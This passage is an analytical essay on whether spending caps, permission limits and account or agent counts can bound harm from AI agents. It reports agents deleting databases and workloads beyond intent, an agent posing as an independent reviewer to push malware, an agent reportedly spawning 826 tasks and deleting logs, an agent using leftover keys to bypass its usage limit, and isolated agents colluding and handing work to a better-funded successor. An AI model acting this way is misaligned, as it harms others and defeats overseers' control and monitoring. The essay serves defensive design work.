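Percentage loss is a much better trigger than tokens or running time, because it measures the harm itself. But the auto-stop can't act until some of the harm has happened, and it doesn't undo the agent's trades. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes it as halting trades, not as selling what the customer already holds. Suppose an agent puts a $10,000 portfolio into one cryptocurrency, with the auto-stop set at 5%. When the portfolio drops to $9,500, the agent stops trading. If the price falls another 40% before the customer looks, the portfolio is worth $5,700. The auto-stop may even increase the loss by preventing the agent from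 selling. It can also go off because the whole market has fallen, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

Agents can also buy market data through Coinbase, and these payments have separate limits. Coinbase caps each payment at 5 USDC (about $5 in digital currency), so a thousand payments would total about $5,000 unless another account control stopped them. The documentation warns that Coinbase's servers don't enforce a research budget just because the agent has been told about it. This warning is sensible because agents sometimes ignore budgets they can see.

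Coinbase's strongest protection is older than Agent Controls and works like the prepaid card. Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio, put in only what they are willing to risk, and restrict the agent to it. If the agent only buys and sells cryptocurrency there, its trades can't lose more than the customer put in. However, these portfolios don't support futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date, and the agent has to use the customer's default portfolio for US futures. Customers would have particular reason to isolate futures trading, because a small deposit can control a much larger position.

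### A one-cent action under a $50 cap

All of these limits mainly benefit the person who pays. An agent can harm other people without costing its owner anything at the time.

Suppose a clinic has an agent that emails appointment reminders. Each email costs a cent, and the clinic caps the agent's spending at $50 a day. One day the agent emails a stranger a list of 10,000 patients and their diagnoses. That email uses 0.02% of the agent's daily budget. If the leak does an average of $20 of harm to each patient, the total harm is $200,000.

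Lowering the cap to $5 would cut the number of emails the agent can send from 5,000 to 500, but one email is enough to cause the leak. The clinic would have to set the cap below a cent to prevent it, which would also block every reminder. A spending alarm wouldn't help either, because the email that leaks the information costs the same as any other.

More generally, if each action costs at least a dollars and can do at most h dollars of harm to others, then a cap of c dollars gives the bound

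harm to others ≤ (c / a) × h.

For the clinic, the bound is 5,000 × $200,000, or $1 billion. That figure is far too high to be useful, and calculating it requires knowing h, which depends on what the agent can reach, not on what it spends. If the clinic's agent had no access to the patient list, h would be much smaller under the same $50 cap. If the harmful action is free, as when an agent deletes records it has permission to delete, a is zero and a spending cap gives no bound.

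The clinic itself could also lose more than $50, because patients could sue it or a regulator could fine it, as the SEC fined Knight. A prepaid balance limits what the agent can spend, but not what its owner may later owe. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the clinic a reason to protect its patients, but the cap itself doesn't protect them.

The DN42 case included both kinds of harm. According to Cross, the agent sent excessive traffic to the network, and members spent time trying to stop it. The agent's owner was not billed for that time. A $50 cap would probably have reduced the traffic, because the agent relied on expensive servers to scan the network. But the agent also took up members' attention by opening requests on the network's registry and joining its chat channels, which cost almost nothing.

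### Do large campaigns need money?

A defender of spending caps could reply that one misdirected email is a small harm compared with organised crime, and that defrauding or hacking thousands of people takes servers, accounts and paid services. If an attacker spends k dollars to reach each victim, a cap of c dollars does limit the campaign to c / k victims, but how much protection this gives depends on how large k is.

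Puri's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of writing phishing emails. Even with the largest model Puri considered, an A100 chip at full speed could write the 25,000 emails of the biggest simulated campaign in about 40 minutes. Real systems run well below full speed, but even at 1% of it, the chip would need about 66 hours. At $1.80 an hour, the price Heim and Koessler assume for renting a newer chip, the text would cost about $120.

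That is about half a cent per email, so a $50 cap would still pay for the text of more than 10,000 emails.

This estimate leaves out the images, the stolen email accounts and the work of moving the money afterwards. If those raised the cost to $5 per email, a $50 cap would allow only ten emails, too few for a campaign that relies on finding a few careless people among thousands. But an attacker who wants one company to make one large transfer may need only a handful of emails to the right employees, so even a tight cap wouldn't prevent that kind of fraud.

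The evidence on cyberattacks is more limited. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes attackers who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used several AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials, such as passwords, in under six hours. The article doesn't give the cost. If those agents had spent money as quickly as the one that scanned DN42, six hours would have cost about $1,600, or less than a dollar per credential. This is only a rough guide, because the DN42 agent was doing a completely different job.

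The attack cost $272 an hour, so a $50 cap would have stopped it after 11 minutes. But attackers who run their own agents choose the budget, so a cap protects outsiders only if someone else sets it, such as the computing provider.

Caps on ordinary customers' accounts can also hinder attackers, who often spend other people's money. Wiggers reports that thieves took a three-person agency's access keys, which work like passwords for cloud services, and ran up $14,000 in a day using Claude. Rod Danan, another victim of the Google account thefts, was billed $10,138 after about 30 minutes. If every account had a working cap of $50 a day, an attacker who needed $10,000 of computing in a day would have to steal 200 keys instead of one. This would make large attacks run from stolen accounts considerably harder, but a $120 phishing campaign would need only three keys.

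## Do permissions measure how much harm an agent can do?

The clinic's agent could leak 10,000 diagnoses for one cent because it had permission to open the patient list. An agent's permissions limit what it can do, but it's hard to turn a list of them into a measure of harm.

### Read, write, delete and administer

Most computer systems distinguish four kinds of rights. A read right lets an agent see data, a write right lets it add or change data, and a delete right lets it remove data. An administer right lets it change settings and control the rights of others, and sometimes its own.

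Read, write and delete permissions are a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. An agent that can write to a file but not delete it can still erase the contents by overwriting them. Reading a file doesn't change it, but an agent needs read access to leak a patient list.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) applies the rule of least privilege to agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers. By default, the agents can only look up objects, list them and watch them for changes. They get further rights for a type of task, rather than for everything the product might do. An agent that answers questions about servers and sometimes restarts them would have the right to restart a server only when that is its task.

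Even a carefully chosen permission can allow too much. Narasimha points out that a Kubernetes role that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running also lets it set the number to zero, which shuts the program down. To block only that change, the company needs a second check that examines the contents of each request.

### Forty read rights and one delete right

An agent whose only permission is to delete a company's sole copy of its booking database is far more dangerous than one that can read forty folders of public documentation, even though the second agent has forty times as many permissions.

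Permissions form a set, and sets have only a partial order. Let H(A) be the worst harm an agent can do with the set of rights A. If B contains every right in A, then

H(A) ≤ H(B),

because extra rights never reduce what an agent can do. If neither set contains the other, as with these two agents, the sets alone don't tell us which is worse.

A company could try to fix this by giving each right a risk score and adding up the scores, but a sum misses how rights combine. If the clinic's agent can read the patient list but can't send anything out, it can't leak the list. Suppose that if it can send email but can't see the list, the worst it can do is $1,000 of nuisance. With both rights, it can do $200,000 of harm. Scores of 0 and 1,000 would therefore add up to far less than the risk of the pair. Raising the score for reading to 199,000 would fix the total, but would make a harmless read-only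 agent look almost as dangerous as one that can leak the list. Adding scores also overstates the risk of overlapping rights, since two ways to delete the same database are no worse than one.

Some engineers therefore look for dangerous combinations of permissions. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, asks whether a single agent can read private data, read content from people the company doesn't control, and send data out. An agent that can do all three can leak data after reading one malicious email. Removing any one of these permissions blocks that attack, however many others the agent has.

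### What an agent can reach

An agent can reach a right directly, if somebody granted it that right, or indirectly, if it can use other rights it already has to get it.

Let R₀ be the rights the company granted, and let R₁ be R₀ plus every right the agent could get by using those in R₀. Repeating this step until there is nothing left to add gives R, the set of all rights the agent can reach. The worst harm the agent can do is therefore H(R), which may be much larger than H(R₀).

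Suppose the company gives the agent that fixes the date bug permission to read the code, edit it, run the tests and read the build server's settings.

| Step | What the agent finds | What it can now do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build settings contain the key for releasing new versions | Install programs on the live server |
| 2 | The live server stores the database password | Read, change and delete bookings |
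| 3 | The database account also manages the backups | Delete the backups |

None of the four rights covers the database, but together they let the agent destroy it and its backups. The most dangerous is a read right. The company could block this route by hiding the build settings, but there may be others. An agent that can edit and run tests can write a test that prints any password stored on the test machine, which it couldn't do with either right alone.

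Narasimha withholds several Kubernetes rights, including the rights to run commands inside other programs, read stored secrets and edit the permission rules, because each leads directly to wider access. Thakker would never let an agent borrow a person's login, because the agent could then reach everything that person can. He would give the agent its own identity and allow only actions that both the agent and the person have permission to take.

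Android phones show how common indirect access is. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user approves one permission, an app's later updates can add others from the same group without asking. For example, an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes can gain the right to send messages. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined about 2.2 million apps that had more than one version and found that 17% had silently gained permissions. It also found 307 pairs of apps by different developers in which one app could get sensitive data through the other without prompting the user. The data included contacts, login credentials and medical records.

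A company can calculate R only from the routes it knows about. A forgotten password in an old file adds a route nobody has listed, so the calculation tends to underestimate what the agent can reach. Thakker recommends running automated tests of the known routes whenever someone adds a tool, and having human testers look for new ones.

An agent's reach can also outlast a session. If an attacker gets an agent to write instructions into its memory or a shared settings file, an agent may follow them in the next session. Thakker therefore advises companies to cancel a hijacked agent's passwords and clean everything it could write to.

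### Two hundred deletions in 90 seconds

Sachin Malhotra (2026), who works on Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code, describes an accident with a cleanup agent in his talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*. The agent listed workloads (programs running on shared servers) that it had classified as no longer needed. A step in its deletion process then produced an empty result, which removed the filter meant to select those workloads, so the command matched every workload.

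The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs, and Malhotra says some of those jobs may not have saved their progress, so the full loss is uncertain.

The agent was using Malhotra's token, a digital pass that carried his rights, including permission to delete workloads. The same permission covered one deletion or 200, so the system would not have refused any of the requests, and an alarm on refused requests would not have gone off.

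### Malhotra's remedies

Removing the agent's right to delete would have prevented the accident, but Malhotra argues that the agent will eventually find something it should delete, and a person will have to do it instead. He would keep the right and limit how the agent uses it.

His main remedy is to cap the rate of every kind of write, with an allowance that refills over time. The allowance can be larger in the agent's own part of the system than in a shared one. After the accident, a neighbouring team capped hourly deletions of each kind of resource in each namespace, a named section of the servers. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent session. The system also has to assign the agent's identity from outside the agent, or the agent could get a new allowance by changing its name.

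Malhotra estimates that a rate cap would have stopped the loop after a few tens of deletions. The benefit would have depended on which workloads the agent deleted first. Suppose the cap was 30 an hour and 5 of the 200 workloads were irreplaceable. If the agent deleted workloads in random order, it would have had a 56% chance of destroying at least one of the five before reaching the cap. If nobody noticed, it could have deleted all 200 in about six hours as its allowance refilled.

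The cap also has to apply to total deletions across all namespaces. If each of the 20 engineers had a namespace with ten workloads, a limit of ten deletions per namespace would have allowed all 200 workloads to be deleted.

Malhotra combines the caps with an alarm on total activity. One of his team's agents investigates failed test jobs, and the team counts how many investigations it opens per hour. One morning the count rose far above normal, and the alarm alerted the engineer on call. Every investigation looked reasonable by itself, but dozens of jobs had failed for the same reason, and the agent was investigating each one separately. The team added an instruction to look for a shared cause first. Malhotra says an instruction like this works about 80% of the time, which is good enough for saving effort but not for preventing deletions.

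Malhotra also requires human approval for actions whose errors would stay hidden. The agent may switch a test back on without approval, because if the test still fails, the failure is visible and somebody can switch it off again. It needs approval to switch a test off, because if it does so wrongly, every check can pass while a bug reaches customers. The two actions look almost identical in a list of permissions.

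His last remedy is to ask whether the agent can undo the action by itself, and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can undo it and the possible damage is acceptable, the system records the action and allows it. Otherwise, somebody else has to approve it. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on for staff and test users, watch for bug reports and switch it off again, but it can't release the feature to customers.

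An agent can't undo the deletion of another engineer's running job, so Malhotra would require human approval for deletions beyond the cap. Narasimha's sample policy is stricter. It bars agents from deleting any workloads themselves and requires them to propose the deletion as a change for someone to review. That would probably have prevented the accident, provided the system then deleted only the workloads the reviewer had approved. The agent's original list may have been fine, since the filter disappeared only after the agent made it.

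### An Amazon outage and a deleted database

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage, which the Financial Times attributed to an AI agent, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

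Amazon rejects this account. It blames the interruption on "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI" and says the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

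The two sides disagree about the AI's responsibility, but both describe a failure of access control. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Whichever side is right, the incident supports limiting what agents can reach.

Amazon described another failure in similar terms in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon had seen incidents with a "high blast radius", an engineering term for how much a single failure can affect. Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that AI wasn't the cause. It said a user's error had a broader impact than its systems should have allowed.

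In a clearer case, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to overly broad settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. Least privilege would have helped with little disruption to the task, because development work can usually be done on a copy.

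### Do permissions predict which apps are malicious?

In Malhotra's accident and the Replit deletion, the agents stayed within their permissions. We can't tell from those cases whether agents with dangerous-looking permissions cause more harm overall. The best data on a similar question come from Android, where researchers have tried for over a decade to identify malicious apps from the permissions they request.

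A typical detector represents each app as a row of ones and zeros that shows which permissions the app requests. The detector learns from apps that researchers have already labelled malicious or harmless. Unlike a count of permissions, this method can take combinations into account.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (Islam and Khan, 2026) tested five such methods on two collections of apps, NATICUSdroid (29,332 apps) and PerMalDroid (1,168 apps). About half the apps in each collection are malicious. The ranges in the table cover the five methods.

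| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Malicious apps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATICUSdroid | NATICUSdroid | about 97% | 96–97% |
| PerMalDroid | PerMalDroid | 89–90% | 87–90% |
| PerMalDroid | NATICUSdroid | 85–87% | 79–84% |
| NATICUSdroid | PerMalDroid | 69–73% | 52–60% |

Permissions help identify malicious apps, but detectors that rely on them can lose much of their accuracy on apps from another source. When Islam and Khan tested detectors trained on the NATICUSdroid collection on apps from PerMalDroid, the false alarm rate rose from 2–3% to 13–14%. One reason is that the same permission can mean different things in different collections. Permission to read a phone's status was the strongest predictor in both, but in NATICUSdroid it mostly pointed to malware, while in PerMalDroid it could point either way, depending on the app's other features.

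Low base rates are a problem here too. If one app in a thousand is malicious, and a detector catches 97% of malicious apps but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. With the error rates in the last row of the table, about 0.4% would be correct.

*DRMD* (2025), a paper on detecting malware as it changes, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80. At 10,000 apps a day, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms, too many to review by hand. It could still help decide which apps to examine first.

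Accuracy also falls as apps change. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on a year of apps and tested it on newer ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The detector also used features other than permissions, so the drop doesn't show how quickly permissions alone become outdated.

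Studies of permissions alone are more encouraging. *Understanding Concept Drift with Deprecated Permissions in Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones, using more than 70,000 apps and 166 permissions. It concludes that permissions are highly effective for detecting malware, and that removing permissions Android had withdrawn or restricted made little difference. *Leveraging the first line of defense* (Guerra-Manzanares, Bahsi and Luckner, 2022) reports an average F1 score of 0.93 across seven years of data for a system designed to cope with changes over time. The system needed only the permissions from Android's first version.

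However, a detector needs fresh examples to stay accurate. In Islam and Khan's experiments, detectors reached about 91% accuracy on PerMalDroid when they were trained on labelled apps from that dataset. A company doing the same for agents would need labelled examples of harmful sessions, which are scarce.

Android malware is probably also an easier case than AI agents. A criminal who writes an app to send expensive text messages has to request permission to send them, so the request is a clue to the criminal's plan. A company chooses an agent's permissions in advance, and they are usually the same in harmful and harmless sessions. Like training compute, a fixed list of permissions can help compare agents, but it can't show which sessions to stop.

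The Android evidence that a change in permissions might be more informative is also weak. Akanji and colleagues found that malicious apps had 1.35 times the odds of silently gaining permissions that harmless apps had. If 17% of harmless apps gained them, about 22% of malicious ones did, so an alarm on such gains would miss most malware and flag many harmless apps.

### Bounding harm without predicting it

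Defenders of permission limits can reasonably say that this matters little, because they want to prevent harm, not predict it. An agent that can't reach a database can't delete it, even if we can't infer from its permissions whether it would try. If the company has found every route in R, the bound covers mistakes, hijacked agents and agents that deliberately cause harm. Unlike a token or spending cap, it can rule out a harm that takes only one action and uses few tokens and little money.

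This is a strong argument for permission limits, but the limits can also block useful work. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. Closed settings, such as a sandbox with no network access, are safer but more restrictive. Wang and colleagues also report that when an agent has to ask for approval each time, rewriting a program's login code can trigger dozens of requests, and users who tire of these may click "always allow", which gives the agent wider access than before.

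A rough calculation shows how much the form of the limit matters. Suppose a cleanup agent makes 40 legitimate deletions a day, and an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour spends two minutes approving each one. Suppose also that an agent without limits has one accident a year like Malhotra's, in which 20 engineers each lose two working days.

| Rule | Approvals per year | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
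| The agent deletes freely | $0 | $32,000 |
| An engineer approves every deletion | $33,000 | $0, if the engineer catches the error |
| The agent may delete 30 workloads an hour without approval | Almost $0 | $4,800 |

With these numbers, requiring approval for every deletion costs about as much as the accident it prevents, while a rate cap prevents most of the loss and hardly affects normal work. The $4,800 figure is based on the assumptions that the loss is proportional to the number of deletions and that someone responds before the allowance refills. If one of the first 30 workloads deleted is irreplaceable, the loss under the cap could be much larger.

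A rate cap doesn't help when a single action could destroy something irreplaceable. The company has to block the action, require approval or make it reversible. For example, it could keep deleted data for 30 days in storage that the agent can't reach. The agent would have the same permission to delete as before, but the company would lose a few hours to a mistaken deletion instead of the whole database.

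Leaks are harder to reverse than deletions, because the clinic can restore a deleted patient list from a backup but can't take back diagnoses that a stranger has read. It can limit a leak by letting the agent see only the names, email addresses and times for tomorrow's 100 appointments. The agent can still send every reminder, but the worst leak shrinks from 10,000 patients to 100 and contains no diagnoses.

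## What do counts of accounts and agent copies show?

Few agent tasks require opening a new account. The clinic's agent can send all its reminders from one email account, and the agent that fixes the date bug can use the code-host account its company gave it. Harmful tasks often require new accounts, because a fraudster needs ones that don't lead back to a real name, and an agent running outside its owner's control would have to rent a server under some name. The number of new accounts is therefore an attractive trip variable, since the normal number of sign-ups is close to zero, while token use varies widely between harmless sessions.

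WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) argues that agents should be controlled when they create accounts, and that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, are inadequate for this. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident it describes is a good test of the idea.

### Two GitHub accounts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

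In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and submitted the code for review. After another developer warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026), the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after the first account's rebuttal so that the two would look independent. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names.

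The developer who raised the alarm didn't realise he was arguing with an AI, according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media. The maintainer refused the code anyway, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that these were real people.

A platform that looks for bulk sign-ups would have missed AISI's agent, which needed only two GitHub accounts. The second account was useful because it made one author look like two people, and a tenth account would have added little. The Brexit campaign in Puri's study used 13,000 automated Twitter accounts, so a limit of 100 accounts per user would catch it easily. For comparison, the 122 runs involved more than 212,000 messages (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*).

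A single account can reach many people. An agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Several projects accepted its code without knowing an AI had written it. The agent later sent unsolicited emails to maintainers.

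A limit of zero new accounts would have worked much better in AISI's case. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, which rarely requires a new account. An alarm on the first sign-up could have gone off before the agent submitted any code. Instead, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

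Counting only new accounts can miss an agent that acts under a false identity through an existing account. The agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same evaluation found and used what it had left. A better trip variable is the number of accounts an agent uses that its operator didn't assign to it, which also covers stolen accounts.

Some harmless agents would exceed a limit of zero new accounts. If one run in 50 signs up for a free weather service or a trial of a testing tool, a company with 10,000 runs a month gets 200 alarms. That is tolerable if each alarm leads to a quick question to the user. For tasks that never need an account, the company can have its gateway refuse sign-up forms instead.

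### A hundred dollars, 826 times

Agents can also start more agents. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports an extreme case from 10 July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to check part of a product's interface. Without asking the user to confirm, the agent reportedly started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model and ran up an estimated $78,000 in charges. It also reportedly deleted most of its logs.

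This story is unconfirmed. Cross appears to be the only source, and misidentified the agent's owner in the DN42 case. The arithmetic is useful even if the story is false.

The estimate comes to about $94 per task. If the user had given each task an allowance of $100, and the tasks had cost about the same, none of them would have reached its limit. Together the 826 tasks could have spent

826 × $100 = $82,600,

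while a single balance of $100 for the whole job would have limited the loss to about $100. In general, N agents with an allowance of c dollars each can spend N × c. If the agent decides how large N is, the allowance doesn't bound the total at all.

Allowances per task might still have reduced the loss if the spending was uneven. Cross reports that one group of 104 tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. He said they would have cost around $300,000 at standard speed, or about 50 cents per million. At that price, the 104 tasks would have cost about $74,000, leaving $4,000 for the other 722. An allowance of $100 per task would have cut the bill to about $14,000. The two cases involved different models, so these estimates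 are rough.

Small automatic payments can add up in the same way. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), technology editor Albergotti describes returning from a trip to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days, because Codex was stuck in a loop. He had never limited the number of top-ups, and the charges came to just under $500.

A company could set an alarm based on the number of agents running. An unexpected jump from one agent to 826 would be easy to notice, but a low threshold would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. At that rate, an alarm set at three agents would flag over 100,000 of every million users each week. Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 agents, which made 7.6 million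 requests in a month, and OpenAI paid for all of it. An alarm set at 50 agents would have flagged that project. Raising the threshold to 500 would have avoided this and still flagged the reported run of 826 if most of its tasks ran at the same time. Neither threshold would have flagged AISI's agent, which did most of its harm alone.

### One balance for the whole run

Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, lets users of its agent tools cap the money, tokens or working time for a whole run. Every agent that the run starts draws on the same budget, which Docker's *Budget* documentation describes as "one shared pot". The documentation explains that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its budget just by starting more agents.

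Users can add smaller named budgets for particular agents, and the run stops as soon as one runs out. This helps keep an agent stuck in a loop from using up the balance it shares with the others. All of these limits are off unless the user sets them.

*Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a test version of Codex added a similar feature in August 2026. Until then, Codex did not add up the tokens that a main agent and its helpers used. The feature is off by default, and the reported run in July used an earlier version without it.

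Agents sharing a balance can still spend more than it holds. When Codex's balance reaches zero, each agent finishes its current response before stopping. A single agent overspends by only a small amount, but if 826 agents are each halfway through a 50-cent response when a $100 balance runs out, the run costs about $513.

While testing TokenOps, a system for controlling what agents spend, Microsoft found that two agents could together spend $4 on a run capped at $2. One agent searched the web and the other summarised its findings. Each kept its own count, starting from zero, and every check passed because neither agent exceeded $2. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and update. Before each call, the software can also calculate the most the call could cost and block it if the balance is too low.

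A shared ledger works only if it is up to date. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and corrects the shared count after each call, because checking the shared ledger first would slow every call. If ten agents each read that $1 is left and each starts a 90-cent call, together they spend $9. Checking the shared ledger before each call prevents this if the ledger also reserves the money when it approves a call.

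Microsoft tested the system on 27 trials. The average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within their cap rose from 18 to 26. The runs were small and cheap, and Microsoft says the controls can't tell whether an agent's answer is right. The test is evidence that shared accounting saves money, but not that it catches harmful agents.

The limit also has to apply to something the agent can't create more of. Docker gives every new session a new budget, and restarting its server resets the count. Codex also gives a resumed session a full budget. As with token caps, the company therefore needs a limit on the user's account as well. If the agent can open more accounts, the limit has to apply to something higher up, such as the company's prepaid balance. Dividing that balance between agents without exceeding it is a separate problem with an exact solution.

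### Who decides which agent is which?

A shared limit works only if the software can tell which actions belong to the same run. Malhotra's cap on deletions depends on this too, because an agent that could rename itself would get a new allowance. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example when a program picks a random name every time it restarts.

The company can prevent this by having the software that launches agents assign their identifiers. When a run starts, the launcher gives it an identifier and signs it with a key that agents can't read. If an agent starts a helper, the launcher gives the helper the same run identifier. Every tool and gateway checks the signature, counts the action under that run and refuses any request without a valid identifier. The name an agent uses for itself in messages doesn't affect the count.

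In Microsoft's system, a thin layer of software around the model attaches the run's identifier to each call, even when the run uses several providers. Many gateways instead count spending by access key. A run with three keys then has three budgets, and 20 unrelated runs that share one key can use up each other's budget.

This accounting misses any use that bypasses it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's post on OpenAI's user forum, describes an agent that reached its usage limit in July 2026 and wrote its own program to keep working. The program used access keys the developer had left in a file. It made 1,917 paid requests in a day, costing roughly $453, and none of them appeared in Codex's own log. The developer found them on the billing page, which showed $812.47 for the month against a spending limit of $600. The program could also switch to Google's models, and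 Google billed him separately.

This is one user's account, but it is plausible, because the agent had been told to continue until it finished and it could read the keys. If the gateway had stored the keys and added them to approved requests itself, the agent's program would have had no keys to log in with.

The same arrangement works for accounts on outside websites. GitHub can't read a company's run identifiers, so it can't tell when one agent is behind two accounts. The company can give the agent a single GitHub account, keep the password in the gateway and refuse logins to any other account. To do this, the gateway has to decrypt the agent's traffic and block services like Tor that would hide it.

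### Which total would have stood out at Hugging Face?

The largest known case of agents working together without permission is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

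The number of agents wouldn't have raised suspicion, because OpenAI had launched them all deliberately. The 1,200 that made contact were at most about 6% of the total. A limit on each agent's messages wouldn't have helped much either. These agents sent about 58 messages each on average, so a limit of 100 each would have allowed 120,000 in total.

The number of messages between agents would have stood out immediately, because it should have been zero. Within a few hours of the first message, on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. An alarm set at one message, or even at a thousand, would have given OpenAI about two days to stop the agents before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. An alarm on the number of agents connecting to Hugging Face might also have worked, but only once the attack was under way.

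It's easy to see in hindsight which total to count. But to count messages between agents, a company has to monitor every route by which one agent can leave information for another. AISI's agents found such a route on GitHub, where one agent posted public offers to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. A company that overlooks a route when isolating its agents may well fail to monitor it too.

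The incident also shows how agents can get around individual budgets by cooperating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that set up the message board was running low on its computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more. The successor then assigned work to the others. The project continued even though the limit on the first agent's computing ended that agent's part in it. A shared limit might not have stopped the project either, since a budget large enough for tens of thousands of agents leaves plenty for 1,200.

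### The cost of proving who you are

All the controls above apply to the company that runs the agent. They don't protect anyone from a person who wants an agent to open false accounts, so websites might respond by asking every new user for proof of identity.

Requiring identity documents at sign-up would affect far more people than agents. Suppose a code-sharing site gets 100,000 sign-ups a day, and 100 of them come from agents posing as people. If 3% of genuine users have no suitable document or don't want to hand one over, the site turns away about 3,000 people a day to stop at most 100 agents. Some of those people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as developers of software for avoiding censorship. The site would also hold a large collection of identity documents that could be stolen.

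Even a perfect check at sign-up wouldn't stop an agent from using an account that a real person had opened and then sold, lent or lost. Checking again at every login would prevent some of this, but it would burden everyone else much more than a single check at sign-up.

A site can limit these drawbacks by asking for proof only where identity matters. Anyone could open an account and report a bug, but people who want to approve changes to widely used software would have to prove who they are. A project can also ignore endorsements from accounts it doesn't know, which would have made the second account in AISI's case useless. A record of good contributions is less reassuring than it used to be, since Kai Gritun built one in two weeks.

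A member of the public opened the malicious code in an isolated environment, found the malware and warned the maintainer, who refused the code. This did not require identifying the agent, and the same review would have worked against a human attacker whose identity had been verified. But this kind of review takes people's time, and AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

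## What can be guaranteed about an agent that stays within budget?

A company that gives 826 agents one shared balance of $100 can prove that together they will never spend more than $100. The proof requires some arithmetic and a correctly built meter, and it holds even if the agents make mistakes, try to overspend or are taken over by an attacker.

The company would usually rather know whether the agents will do unacceptable harm. Let R be the amount they use, B the budget, H the harm they do and h the most harm the company will accept. A good meter can guarantee that R ≤ B. To conclude that H ≤ h, the company also needs a second premise:

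if R ≤ B, then H ≤ h.

This premise is true of a prepaid card when the only possible harm is losing the money on it, but not of the clinic's agent, which can leak 10,000 diagnoses for one cent however good the metering is.

Even R ≤ B takes more care than it seems to, and some systems that offer budgets don't guarantee it.

### Contracts with several limits

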